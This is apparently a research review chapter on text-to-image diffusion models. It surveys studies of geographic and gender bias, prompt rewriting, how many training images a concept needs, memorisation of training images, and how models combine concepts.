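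The largest recent audit in this group, *GeoDiv* (Basu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), also names the country in every prompt, so it tests the details the prompt still leaves open. The researchers generated 160,000 pictures of ten things in 16 countries with three versions of Stable Diffusion and a newer model, FLUX.1. Gemini answered questions about each picture and rated the wealth it showed from 1 (impoverished) to 5 (luxury). Its wealth ratings correlated well with those of people from the countries shown (0.76). Pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia averaged 2.31, while those of Japan, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom averaged 3.53. Of the pictures of cars in Nigeria, 77% had a dirt or gravel road in the background, while 85% of those in the United States had a paved one. In the Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures, 99% of Egyptian houses were stone.

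Nigeria has many dirt roads, so these numbers alone don't show that the models exaggerate. Comparisons with real pictures are better evidence that the output is too narrow. On a scale from 0 to 1, the variety of the objects themselves was 0.60 in GeoDE and 0.44 in the generated pictures. The caption study also compared Stable Diffusion 1.3's pictures with its training data, using prompts such as "photo of a car in India" and training pictures with similarly short captions. The training pictures were 2.7 times as varied. Most generated pictures looked plausible for the country but covered almost none of the range of the real ones. The model had therefore learned some of what the data shows about each country but lost much of the variety, as happens when guidance is strong.

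Newer models don't do better on this measure. In *GeoDiv*, Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the most varied objects and version 3.5 the least varied. FLUX.1 made every country look richer and better maintained, but with little variation. *DIG In* had also found that version 2.1 of the model behind Stable Diffusion scored lower than version 1.5, perhaps because of additional training on attractive pictures. This explanation fits the arithmetic of preferences above, but the versions also differ in their data and other training.

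### Engineers, mechanics and the wording of captions

Audits of how models draw people usually name an occupation in the prompt and count the results. *Stable Bias*, by Luccioni and colleagues (2023), is an early example. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) describe the default person in Stable Diffusion as a "light-skinned, Western man" in their paper's title. Bianchi and colleagues (2023) found that stereotypes persisted even when the prompt contradicted them.

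These results don't show whether the model copies an imbalance from its data or makes it worse. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, tested this for sex, using 62 occupations and the published training data of Stable Diffusion. They generated 500 pictures for each occupation with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and compared them with up to 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation. CLIP classified the faces as male or female. If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ the percentage in the training pictures, the amplification is

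$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

For engineers, women appeared in 25% of the training pictures but only 10% of the generated ones, so $A = 40 - 25 = 15$ points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, which looks like strong amplification.

The captions explain much of this gap. People tend to mention a worker's sex when it is unexpected. Captions gave the sex for 68% of the training pictures of female mechanics, compared with 30% of those of male mechanics. The prompts never gave it. Among training pictures of engineers, women made up 10% of those whose captions also left out the sex, the same share as in the output, and 40% of those whose captions gave it. The training data included many female engineers, but mostly under captions such as "female engineer", so the word "engineer" alone rarely produced one.

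| How Seshadri and colleagues matched captions and prompts | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't mention sex | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates the model's amplification. Many of those captions state the person's sex, and the model followed them 98.4% of the time, which left little room for amplification. With only captions that don't mention sex, amplification is 2.05 points, still far below 12.57.

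Some amplification therefore remains, and its size depends on the prompt. With both restrictions, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. An auditor who uses a single prompt can easily mistake the effect of its wording for a general property of the model. Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP to encode prompts, so Seshadri and colleagues couldn't separate CLIP's biases from those of the pictures.

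The result is less reassuring for users than for anyone judging the training method, because someone who types "an engineer" still gets a smaller share of women than the collection contains. The model reproduces a habit of caption writers, so rewriting the captions might change the default without changing the pictures. The same could be true of countries if captions name a place more often when it seems unusual.

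### Training data, official statistics and ideals

Whether 10% is too few women among a model's pictures of engineers depends on the comparison. That share is 15 percentage points lower than in all the training pictures of engineers, but the same as in those with captions like the prompt. If official statistics showed that women made up 16% of a country's engineers (an invented figure), the model's share would be 6 points too low. Compared with an ideal of equal numbers, it is 40 points too low.

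Comparing a model's output with its training data tests the learning method, provided that the captions match the prompts. Comparing the output with official statistics tests the data and the model together, but it requires choosing whose statistics to use, because a prompt in English could come from almost anywhere. The caption study compared its data with world figures for eight things, such as cars, roads and beaches. On average, 33.8% of countries appeared less than two thirds as often as expected from those figures, and 32.4% appeared more than one and a half times as often.

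Deciding what a model should ideally draw requires a judgement that can't be derived from a dataset. In *GeoDiv*, Basu and colleagues considered whether a good model should show every country as prosperous or show the full range of wealth, and chose the full range. FLUX.1 does well by the first standard but badly by the second. The formula for amplification also relies on an ideal, since it counts distance from 50% as bias. A model that drew the same proportion of women as the training data would have zero amplification but could still have a large bias.

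### Captioning and redrawing the same picture

A model's defaults can also accumulate when its output shapes its next prompt. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) had Stable Diffusion XL draw a picture from a prompt, had LLaVA, a model that can describe pictures, caption it, and used the caption as the next prompt. They ran this loop 700 times for 100 rounds each, with varied starting prompts and seven levels of randomness. All the runs ended in one of a few kinds of generic picture. Twelve motifs dominated, including lighthouses in storms and grand interiors.

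The twelve motifs that the loop settles on are probably not the most common scenes in the training data. The loop alternates between sampling a picture given a caption, $p(x \mid c)$, and a caption given a picture, $p(c \mid x)$. If both distributions matched the same collection of captioned pictures, this would be Gibbs sampling, a standard statistical method. Over a long run, the loop would then produce each kind of picture as often as it appears in the collection, provided that it could move between all the kinds. A loop trained perfectly on LAION-5B would often produce shop products and presentation slides. Since the loop settles on twelve motifs instead, either at least one of the two models departs from the distribution of the data, or the two learned from very different data.

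Guidance and training on attractive pictures could bias the generator toward dramatic scenery. The captioner could contribute by leaving things out, because the generator works only from the caption. An earlier experiment, *Analyzing Recursiveness in Multimodal Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), provides some evidence of this kind of loss. From the tenth generation on, fewer than 40% of the pictures in loops that began with a toilet still showed one. Fire hydrants disappeared similarly, but people, elephants, trains and apples lasted better. Either model could have dropped the toilets, and reading the captions from just before the toilets disappeared would help show which one did.

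Hintze and colleagues also tried other pairs of models and found that the loops still converged, so LLaVA can't be the only cause, though other captioners may share its biases. A stronger test would keep the generator fixed and have people write the captions, then keep the captioner fixed and vary the generator's training data. If the lighthouses still appeared with human captions but disappeared when the training data changed, the data would be the likelier source. Such loops can also settle quickly. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026), which began with descriptions or photographs of emotions, successive pictures were generally very similar from the second round on.

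Stock pictures also appear without a loop. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes how Midjourney, a commercial generator, produces the same few pictures for quite different prompts that it apparently can't interpret. One is a woman with a bird in place of a hat. Adding a style to the prompt changes the look but keeps the motif. Abstract words leave even more to the model than "a house" does. In *ACVA-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 repeatedly drew rings and hearts for "marriage", and open arms or released birds for "freedom". Other models drew the same words differently, so a model can learn other motifs for them.

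### Rewriting the prompt

Many commercial systems now pass the prompt through a language model that adds details before the image is generated, and the user often never sees the new version. In the formula at the start of this section, this rewriting replaces the data's $p(a \mid c)$ with proportions set by the language model. If the language model changed half of all requests for "an engineer" to "a female engineer" and the other half to "a male engineer", an image model that followed such words as reliably as Stable Diffusion followed its training captions would draw about 50% women instead of 10%. This approach requires no new pictures or retraining. OpenAI's system card for DALL·E 3 describes rewriting prompts that leave people's appearance open.

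Rewriting prompts can also introduce stereotypes. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) sent 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", to DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They sent each prompt without a country and in 31 combinations of country or region and language, such as "a living room in Italy" in Italian. They measured how far the rewritten prompt with a country differed in meaning from the one without. The difference was smallest for the United States in all three systems, followed by the United Kingdom and Germany. The prompts without a country were in English, which could favour English-speaking countries, but Germany's were in German and still came closer to the default than Australia's.

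The language model often added the same details whatever the subject. Between 77% and 96% of the rewritten prompts for Switzerland and the Nordic countries contained at least one of the ten most distinctive words, such as "snow" or "chalet". The model added snow and pines to prompts about Finland even when the subject was advertising or politics, and it added pyramids and pharaohs to prompts about Egypt. Since the language model wrote these words, a snowy picture of a Finnish office from such a system is poor evidence about the pictures the image generator was trained on.

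To separate the effects of prompt rewriting from those of the image model, Urman and colleagues gave both the original and the rewritten prompts for four English-speaking settings to two open image models that don't rewrite prompts. The rewritten prompts added kangaroos to images of Australia, and cobblestones and pubs to images of Britain. The original prompts for the United States produced no distinctive cultural details. Those for India already produced bindis, dhotis and curry, which must have come from the image models, and the rewriting added marigolds and the Taj Mahal.

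## 2023 to 2025: How many images of a thing a model needs

Rewriting a prompt helps only if the image model can draw what the new words name. Generators draw some things reliably and fail at others, and one likely reason is concept frequency, the number of training images that show each thing. Several groups have tried to measure how many images a model needs before it can draw a bird or a face, or imitate a painter's style. Others have studied what happens when many of those images are copies of one picture.

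### Counting the images of a concept

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts appear in five training sets, which range from about 3 million to 400 million image-caption pairs. The concepts came from 27 standard tests and include the categories of recognition tests and the nouns in test captions and prompts.

To count how often each concept appears, a program first reduced every word in the captions to its dictionary form, so that a search for "dog" also finds "dogs", and indexed which captions contain which words. For a name of several words, it kept the captions that contain all of them. A tagging network called RAM++ then recorded which of the 4,029 concepts each image seemed to show. A concept's frequency is the number of image-caption pairs that both searches found.

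Searching only the captions would have included many images that don't show the thing named. In YFCC, the set of Flickr photographs, the image and caption had no concept in common in 36% of pairs. The figure for LAION-400M was 5%, probably because filtering with CLIP had already removed the worst mismatches. But requiring a match in both image and caption excludes a lamp in a picture captioned "bedroom", even though a generator still trains on it.

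Counts are least reliable for rare things, where a few errors make a large difference. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) counted words in LAION-400M's captions and reduced this noise by dropping every word with a frequency of 10,000 or less. This left 21,718 words but removed the rare concepts.

In every dataset that Udandarao and colleagues examined, over two thirds of the concepts had almost no images relative to the size of the set, a pattern known as a long tail. The same concepts also tended to be rare across datasets, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97 for the four sets compared, even though the sets differed in size and filtering. Merging several web collections is therefore unlikely to fill the gaps in any of them.

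### Ten times the images for each step

Udandarao and colleagues compared these counts with the performance of 34 models. Ten were versions of CLIP, which they tested on recognising images and matching them with text, and 24 were image generators. Performance generally rose by about the same amount each time the frequency rose tenfold, or in symbols

$$s(f) \approx a + b \log_{10} f$$

where $f$ is the concept's frequency and $s$ is the model's score on it.

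Suppose people recognise a concept in 20% of a model's pictures when the training data contains 100 images of it, in 35% when it contains 1,000 and in 50% when it contains 10,000 (all three scores are invented). Then $b$ is 15 points and $a$ is −10. The first 15-point gain takes 900 more images and the next takes 9,000. Doubling the number of images adds about 4.5 points from any starting number. The line has to flatten eventually, because it would otherwise pass 100% at about 21.5 million images.

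If the rule holds, making the whole dataset ten times larger adds 15 points to every concept, so a bird with a hundredth as many pictures as another stays 30 points behind. Adding 900 pictures of a bird that has 100 would give that bird the same 15 points.

The CLIP results show that the pattern is strong but incomplete. The table gives recognition accuracy, in percent, for one CLIP architecture trained on four of the datasets.

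| Training set | No images counted | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M | 4.3 | 12.0 | 17.2 | 27.5 | 39.2 |
| CC-12M | 16.5 | 25.6 | 32.1 | 45.7 | 57.1 |
| YFCC-15M | 20.8 | 25.1 | 29.7 | 38.7 | 46.0 |
| LAION-400M | 51.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 61.3 | 70.7 |

Accuracy rises along every row, but the differences between rows are just as large. For concepts with 100 to 1,000 images, the CC-3M model was right 27.5% of the time and the LAION-400M model 61.3%. The rest of the dataset evidently also matters a great deal, so the number of images of each concept better predicts which concepts a given model will do worst on than how well it will do on them.

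The LAION-400M model was also right about half the time for concepts with a count of zero. Some of those zeros must be counting errors, so Udandarao and colleagues left the zero-count concepts out of their main plots. The model may also have learned enough from related concepts to recognise some things it had never seen under their own names.

A frequent concept is more likely to have training images that closely resemble the test images, which could produce the same trend. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues took a 200-million-image version of LAION and removed the 50 million images most similar to the tests. A CLIP model trained on the rest was less accurate but showed the same trend. So did a model trained on 30 million synthetic pairs with a deliberately different mix of concepts. A follow-up, *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*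 (2025), extended the count to combinations of objects and found that frequency also predicts CLIP's performance on them.

### Weaker evidence for generators

The main plots for the 24 generators use an aesthetic score, LAION's automatic estimate of how much people would like a picture. It doesn't measure whether the picture matches the prompt, so a beautiful picture of the wrong bird would score well. The score is also not independent of the counts, which come from LAION-Aesthetics, a dataset that LAION selected with the same kind of score. Sunsets, for example, could be both common in that dataset and high-scoring in the output just because the scoring model rates sunsets highly.

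Udandarao and colleagues used those counts for all 24 generators, although some, such as DALL·E Mini, had trained on other collections. This may matter little, because counts correlate strongly between web datasets. A bigger problem is that about two thirds of the generators are versions or adaptations of Stable Diffusion, so their results are far from independent. Both control experiments used only CLIP models, so no comparable experiment rules out other explanations for the generators' results.

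Automatic scores for how well a picture fits its prompt showed a similar trend, but human ratings from an earlier project were inconsistent, so Udandarao and colleagues ran their own study. They chose 360 people from Wikidata with widely varying numbers of mentions in the captions, used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate a "headshot" of each, and asked six volunteers whether the result matched a reference photograph. Accuracy again rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of mentions. This is much more direct evidence than the aesthetic scores, though it covers only one model and one kind of concept.

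The researchers also assembled 290 of the rarest concepts into a test called "Let It Wag!", and three generators often failed on them. The failures included the ocarina, a small wind instrument, and the chuck-will's-widow, a North American bird. For each generated picture, the researchers found the most similar real photograph and checked whether it showed the same concept. The success rate was 8 to 13 percentage points lower for the 25 rarest concepts than for 25 frequent ones. The newest of the three models, Stable Diffusion XL, had the largest gap. The rare concepts may also be harder because many are birds, snakes and aircraft that differ only in small details.

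Later studies mostly support the link. *Diffusion Lens* (2024) found that the animal species a generator can produce appear more often in LAION's captions than the species it can't. *CuRe* (2025) compared the frequency of cultural artefacts in Stable Diffusion 1.5's training data with people's judgements of the generated pictures, and found only low correlations for art and architecture. It suggests that the correlations are low because so many of those artefacts have very small counts, which would leave little variation in frequency to explain differences in the judgements.

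A model that fails to draw a rare concept may still have learned something about it. *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (2023) improved results for rare categories without retraining the model, by using a few reference photographs to choose the noise from which generation starts. *TaxaAdapter* (2026) connects a diffusion model to a network that has learned how species are related, and it beat other methods even on species with a single training image. That network had its own training images, though, so the combined system drew on more than that single image.

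Developers can also adjust the training. *Imbalance in Balance* (2025) proposes a training loss that compensates for the imbalance between common and rare concepts. The *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes adding synthetic pictures of rare concepts to that model's training data.

### A few hundred pictures of a face or a style

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) looked for the "imitation threshold", the number of training images at which a model begins to imitate a person or an artist recognisably. The proper experiment would be to add a chosen number of pictures of a person to a dataset that has none, train a model from scratch, and repeat with other numbers until the threshold is clear. If 100,000 pictures are available and each run halves the remaining range, this takes about 17 models for a single person, which Verma and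 colleagues estimated would cost 10 million dollars.

They instead compared different people within existing models. They compiled four sets of 400 names each, covering celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. For each name, they retrieved up to 100,000 training images with that name in the caption, then used a face or style recognition network to keep only those that showed the person or the artist's work, which was 60% on average.

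They then generated 1,000 images per name, 200 from each of five prompts, and measured how similar these were to the real ones. For faces, they compared the output only with the ten training photographs that resembled it most, because they didn't want to penalise the model for a lack of variety. Stable Diffusion tends to draw Samuel L. Jackson, for example, at one age and with little or no beard. They then sorted the names by frequency, used a change-detection algorithm to find points where the average similarity shifts, and took the first such point as the threshold.

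| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

Verma and colleagues summarise these thresholds as 200 to 600 images, although several for artists are lower. They attribute the higher numbers for version 2.1 to its different text network, which Stability AI also blamed for the loss of Greg Rutkowski's style. The numbers may also be higher because the researchers counted images in the whole of LAION-5B. Stability AI had filtered the data for version 2.1, so the model may have trained on fewer pictures of each person than the table implies.

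The method makes three assumptions. The first is that people with the same number of images are interchangeable, so the result for one politician with 300 pictures shows what the result would have been for another with 300. The second is that nothing else influences both the number of images and the similarity. The third is that every image contributes equally.

Verma and colleagues support the first assumption by reporting that names with nearly equal counts differ in similarity by almost zero on average. This support is weak because some of their averages are negative, so positive and negative differences can cancel out.

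Exceptions reported in the paper contradict the third assumption. Cacee Cobb appears in 706 training images, well above the threshold, but she is alone in only six of them, and the model draws her poorly. Politicians with under 1,000 images had about twice as many solo pictures as comparable celebrities, which may be why their threshold is lower. Most of the people the model drew well with fewer images than the threshold had been undercounted. The actor Thandiwe Newton seemed to need only 172 images, but a search for "Thandie Newton" found another 12,177.

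People broadly agreed with the automatic results. Fifteen participants rated pictures of 40 celebrities, and their judgements of whether the model had imitated each one matched the threshold's prediction in 82.5% of cases. A single expert agreed with the automatic results for 19 of 20 art styles.

A threshold is compatible with the steady rise that Udandarao and colleagues found for faces, because a change-detection algorithm can place a boundary even on a gradual slope. The threshold of 364 images for celebrities is best read as roughly where recognisable faces become common, so a person with 300 pictures could still be imitated. These numbers apply only to training from scratch, since adding a style to an existing model takes far fewer pictures.

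An earlier test of living artists is consistent with these thresholds. In *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists*, Casper, Guo and colleagues (2023) prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 for artwork by 70 artists, each with more than 100 images in LAION. CLIP then picked the right artist from a list of 73 labels 81% of the time, compared with 8.6% when they repeated the test with random names. CLIP may overstate the model's success, since Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP to process the prompt. Casper and colleagues therefore also compared the output with one real work per artist. For 63 of the 70, the real work was significantly closer to the imitations of that artist than to the imitations of others.

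### Copies of single training images

Stable Diffusion returns a training photograph almost unchanged when prompted with "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist. It also produces an easily recognisable Barack Obama when asked for a photograph of him, but the picture doesn't closely match any training image. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) counts only the Lotz image as memorisation.

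They searched for such copies in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by taking the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated training images and generating 500 pictures from each. Different starting noise normally leads to different pictures, so they suspected a memorised image when at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical. Among the 175 million pictures, they found copies of 94 training images by comparing pixels, and 109 once they also inspected the most likely candidates by eye. That is about one copied image for every 3,200 captions, although they had chosen captions especially likely to produce copies. More than half of the copied images were photographs of a person, and most of the rest were products, logos and posters.

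In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022), Somepalli, Singla and colleagues had used a looser definition that includes a copied object or background. They generated 9,000 pictures from randomly chosen LAION captions and searched 12 million training images for matches. About 170 pictures, or 1.88%, scored above the similarity level at which they saw a lot of copying. The true rate could be higher, since they searched under 0.6% of the training data. None of these pictures copied the image whose caption was the prompt. Prompts containing "Canvas Wall Art Print" produced the same sofa about a fifth of the time, whatever art they described.

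Both studies suggest that duplicates are a major cause of copying. Most of the images that Nasr and colleagues extracted had at least 100 near-copies in the training set. The closest matches that Somepalli and colleagues found had 34.1 copies on average, compared with 11.6 for a typical image. The effect depends on how often an image appears relative to the others. If every image in a dataset appeared 1,000 times, training on it would produce the same model as training for the same number of steps on a set with no duplicates.

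Models can also copy images that aren't duplicated in their training data. When Somepalli and colleagues trained diffusion models on celebrity portraits, the models copied from sets of 300 and 3,000, but not noticeably from the full set of about 30,000. They also found no clear copies from an ImageNet model. Google's Imagen, a larger model than Stable Diffusion, reproduced three of the 500 most unusual images that Nasr and colleagues tried, each of which appeared only once in its training data. The same test on Stable Diffusion found none in 10,000. Memorisation therefore doesn't begin at a fixed number of copies.

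High image quality doesn't prevent copying either. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small images, Nasr and colleagues extracted 301 training images from a diffusion model and 150 from a GAN with the same FID, a standard measure of image quality. FID improves as a model's output gets closer to the training images, so copying them doesn't worsen the score.

### What removing duplicates changed

When Nasr and colleagues removed 5,275 near-duplicates from CIFAR-10 and trained again, the number of copied images fell from 1,280 to 986. They expected a larger effect on web-scale models, where copying depended more strongly on duplicates.

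Stability AI removed duplicates before training Stable Diffusion 2.1, so comparing it with version 1.4 gives a rough test of whether this reduces copying. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) picked about 50 images that each had at least 250 copies in a part of LAION. Version 1.4 reproduced some of them, while version 2.1 reproduced almost none. But when they ran 100,000 prompts from real users through version 2.1, about 1.2% of the pictures scored above the similarity cut-off. Some were false alarms caused by plain textures. The rate can't be compared directly with the earlier 1.88%, because the prompts and the images searched were both different.

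Captions explain part of what remains. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had copied a duplicated image only when the duplicates also had similar captions. To test this, Somepalli and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion further on small datasets in which some images appeared several times. Repeating an image with the same caption increased copying. When each image had 20 machine-written captions that could appear with it, more repetition reduced copying. They compare a caption to a key that retrieves one image from the model's memory, and that works less well when many different captions lead to the same image.

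Duplicate removal also misses images that are only partly the same. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found that models reproduce what he calls templates, in which most of a training image stays the same but some region varies. For example, a shop may have hundreds of pictures of one sofa, each with a different print above it, and a program that looks for identical pictures will keep them all. Webster extracted training images from Stable Diffusion 2.0, DeepFloyd IF and Midjourney v4.

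*You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) says that exact copies have since become much rarer in models trained on deduplicated data, so it tested Stable Diffusion 2.0 only for templates. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) found some whole templates in Stable Diffusion 3.5, though often altered, and in other cases only fragments, such as a person in a particular pose. It could trace one fragment to its source because the same template was already known from version 1.4. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier extraction methods relied on outside help, such as known captions or access to the training images. Failing to find copies in the output of a commercial generator with secret training data is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't copy.

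### Many pictures or many copies

A model can learn which features belong to a castle from a thousand photographs that vary in light, season and camera position, but not from a thousand copies of one photograph, which give it no way to separate the castle from the sky behind it. Both sets count as 1,000 images unless someone removes the duplicates before counting.

Photographs that are all different but look alike fall between these extremes. Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Dominant vs. Dominated*, noticed that the prompt "Neuschwanstein Castle coaster" reliably produces the castle but rarely a coaster. LAION's pictures of the castle nearly all show the same white towers against the same mountains, while the coasters in its pictures vary in shape and material. Jeong and Lee suspected that a concept with such uniform training images crowds out other concepts in the same prompt.

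To test this, they collected pictures of Neuschwanstein, Machu Picchu and the Colosseum, and made five sets of 120 images for each landmark, ranging from very uniform to more varied. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 further on each set. The landmarks were given names containing a meaningless word ("sks castle") so that the model couldn't rely on what it already associated with their real names. Then they combined the new concept with other things in 100 prompts and generated ten images from each.

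A model that answers questions about images judged the results, with five yes-or-no questions about each of the two concepts. If $C_1$ is the number of "yes" answers for the landmark and $C_2$ the number for the other concept, the dominance score is

$$\frac{C_1 \times (5 - C_2)}{25} \times 100$$

A picture that clearly shows both scores 0. One that gets five "yes" answers for the castle and one for the coaster scores 80.

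The scores tended to rise as the training images became more uniform, for all three landmarks and both models. Every set had 120 images, so the number of images can't explain the difference. Uniform images may still help a model learn what something looks like, as the solo portraits of politicians suggest, but they can make the concept hard to combine with anything else.

Jeong and Lee also collected 300 prompts on which Stable Diffusion 1.4 had this problem. Of these, 85% still scored above the cut-off in Stable Diffusion XL and 67% did in PixArt. The problem therefore carries over to other models, but these figures don't measure how common it is, because the researchers selected prompts that had already failed.

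The experiment added a concept to an already trained model, so the effect could be weaker when a model learns a landmark alongside billions of other pictures. Some of the effect may also come from duplication, if the most uniform sets contained near-copies of the same photograph. Repeating the training with near-copies removed from all five sets would show how much of the effect comes from a narrow range of views.

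## 2023 to 2026: How models combine things they never saw together

A diffusion model can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard even if no training photograph shows one. A model that optimized its training objective exactly would only reproduce its training images, so the objective doesn't explain this ability. Researchers have tried to find out what keeps real models from reaching that optimum, and when this leads to sensible new combinations rather than failures.

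### Why the exact optimum only copies

Training mixes a clean image $x_0$ with random noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon$$

An $\alpha$ near 1 means almost no noise, and an $\alpha$ near 0 means almost nothing else. Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the clean image, and training penalises the squared error. The prediction with the smallest average error is the mean of all the clean images that could have led to $x_t$, weighted by how probable each one is. For a training set of images $x_1, \dots, x_N$, that is

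$$\hat{x}(x_t) = \sum_i w_i\, x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t - \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_i \rVert^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

with weights that add up to 1. When there is a lot of noise, the weights are similar and the prediction is a blur of the whole set. As the noise decreases, small differences in distance matter more and more. Suppose that the squared distances to two training images are 10 and 12 (invented figures). At $1-\alpha = 0.5$, the nearer image has about 7 times the weight of the other. At $1-\alpha = 0.1$, it has about 22,000 times the weight.

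Each denoising step moves the picture towards the weighted mean, which brings it closer to the nearest training image and raises that image's weight again. By the end, one image has nearly all the weight and the output is a copy of it. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) describe this feedback in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* and conclude that any originality must come from a failure to learn the optimum. Large models do produce copies, mostly of heavily duplicated images, but these are a small part of their output.

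### Two halves of a dataset

In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model's output depends on the particular photographs in its training set. They used celebrity portraits, shrunk to 80 × 80 pixels and filtered for duplicates. They trained pairs of networks on sets with no image in common, then started both networks from the same noise. If the output depended on the particular training photographs, the two networks should produce different images.

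When trained on 1 to 100 images each, both networks copied their own training images. With 1,000, the output resembled a training image but was distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly the same face, and it did not resemble the closest image in either training set. The error on training images also matched the error on new ones, so the networks had stopped memorising.

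The size of the network gives a rough idea of why this happens. It has 7.6 million parameters, and 1,000 images of this size contain 6.4 million pixels. The network can't store 100,000 such images exactly, so it has to find something they share. The close match at 1,000 may be partly a coincidence, since a parameter doesn't hold exactly one pixel. But Kadkhodaie and colleagues also say the transition depends on the size and complexity of the images relative to the network's capacity.

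The networks produced plausible faces partly because of their design, which limited capacity doesn't account for. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that, when removing noise, the networks mostly keep wave-like patterns that follow outlines or fill smooth areas, which suits photographs well. When the researchers rearranged the pixels of every portrait in the same way, so that neighbouring pixels no longer belonged together, the networks did much worse. The rearranged portraits contain the same information, so the data alone can't explain the networks' success with the originals.

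The agreement between the two networks shows that the result didn't depend on which photographs each one received, but the result could still be wrong. Both sets came from the same collection of portraits and share its gaps, so the networks could agree perfectly and both be unable to draw a kind of face that the collection lacks. The researchers also ran the test on photographs of bedrooms, but always with small networks and one subject at a time, whereas a web-scale model has to learn many concepts from far fewer than 100,000 images each.

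### Patchworks of training images

Kamb and Ganguli went further and predicted individual pictures. They studied convolutional networks, which compute each output pixel from the pixels around it and use the same rule at every position. Such a network can't compare the whole picture with whole training images. The best it can do is to compare the small patch around each pixel with patches from anywhere in the training set:

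$$\hat{x}(x_t)[p] = \sum_q w_q(p)\, q_{\text{centre}}, \qquad w_q(p) \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t[\text{patch at } p] - \sqrt{\alpha}\,q \rVert^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right)$$

Here $p$ is a pixel, $q$ runs over all training patches and $q_{\text{centre}}$ is the middle pixel of a patch. The same feedback now works separately in each part of the picture, so different parts can settle on patches from different training images.

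Their simplest example has only two training images, one all black and one all white. The exact optimum returns one or the other. A model limited to patches of 3 × 3 pixels can produce any picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of its own patch. A picture with a black upper half and a white lower half qualifies, since a pixel at the border shares its colour with six of the nine pixels in its patch. The number of such pictures grows exponentially with the size of the image.

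To test the theory, they gave the formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the results pixel by pixel. The four datasets contained small images of handwritten digits, clothes, everyday objects and animals, and faces. The median $r^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match, was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the dataset and the network. The formula needs no training, but they had to use measurements from trained networks to set the patch size at each noise level. The patches start large and shrink to less than about five pixels across in the late steps.

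The shrinking patches also explain a familiar error. Both the networks and the formula produced trousers with three legs and tops with three sleeves. Each part of a picture depends only on the few pixels around it, so the number of legs or sleeves elsewhere in the picture has no effect on it.

The theory fits less well when a network also has attention layers, which let distant parts of an image affect each other. For one such network, trained on the small pictures of objects and animals, the median $r^2$ fell to 0.77. The exact optimum, which only copies training images, scored 0.48 on the same pictures. The network often seemed to turn the formula's patchwork into a recognisable object, and the theory doesn't explain how.

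The two accounts may be compatible. Two halves of a large set of portraits contain nearly the same small patches, so networks that work with patches should produce similar faces when trained on either half. But neither account covers prompts. Combining patches a few pixels wide can explain a new arrangement of fur and background, but not why the bear ends up on the skateboard.

### Withholding a combination

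Researchers can test whether a model can combine concepts by training it on all but a few combinations and then requesting the missing ones. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023), by Maya Okawa and colleagues, did this with coloured shapes. The model first memorised its training images, then learned to draw combinations it hadn't trained on, beginning with those most like the training images. It could make a new combination only once it had learned each component, and this ability then appeared quite suddenly.

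Okawa and colleagues explain the jump by noting that the success rates for separate abilities multiply. In an invented example, a prompt specifies a shape, a colour and a size, and a model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. It gets all three right in 12.5% of its pictures. If each ability improves steadily to 90%, that rate rises to 73%. A test that counts only complete successes will therefore show little improvement for a long time and then a rapid rise.

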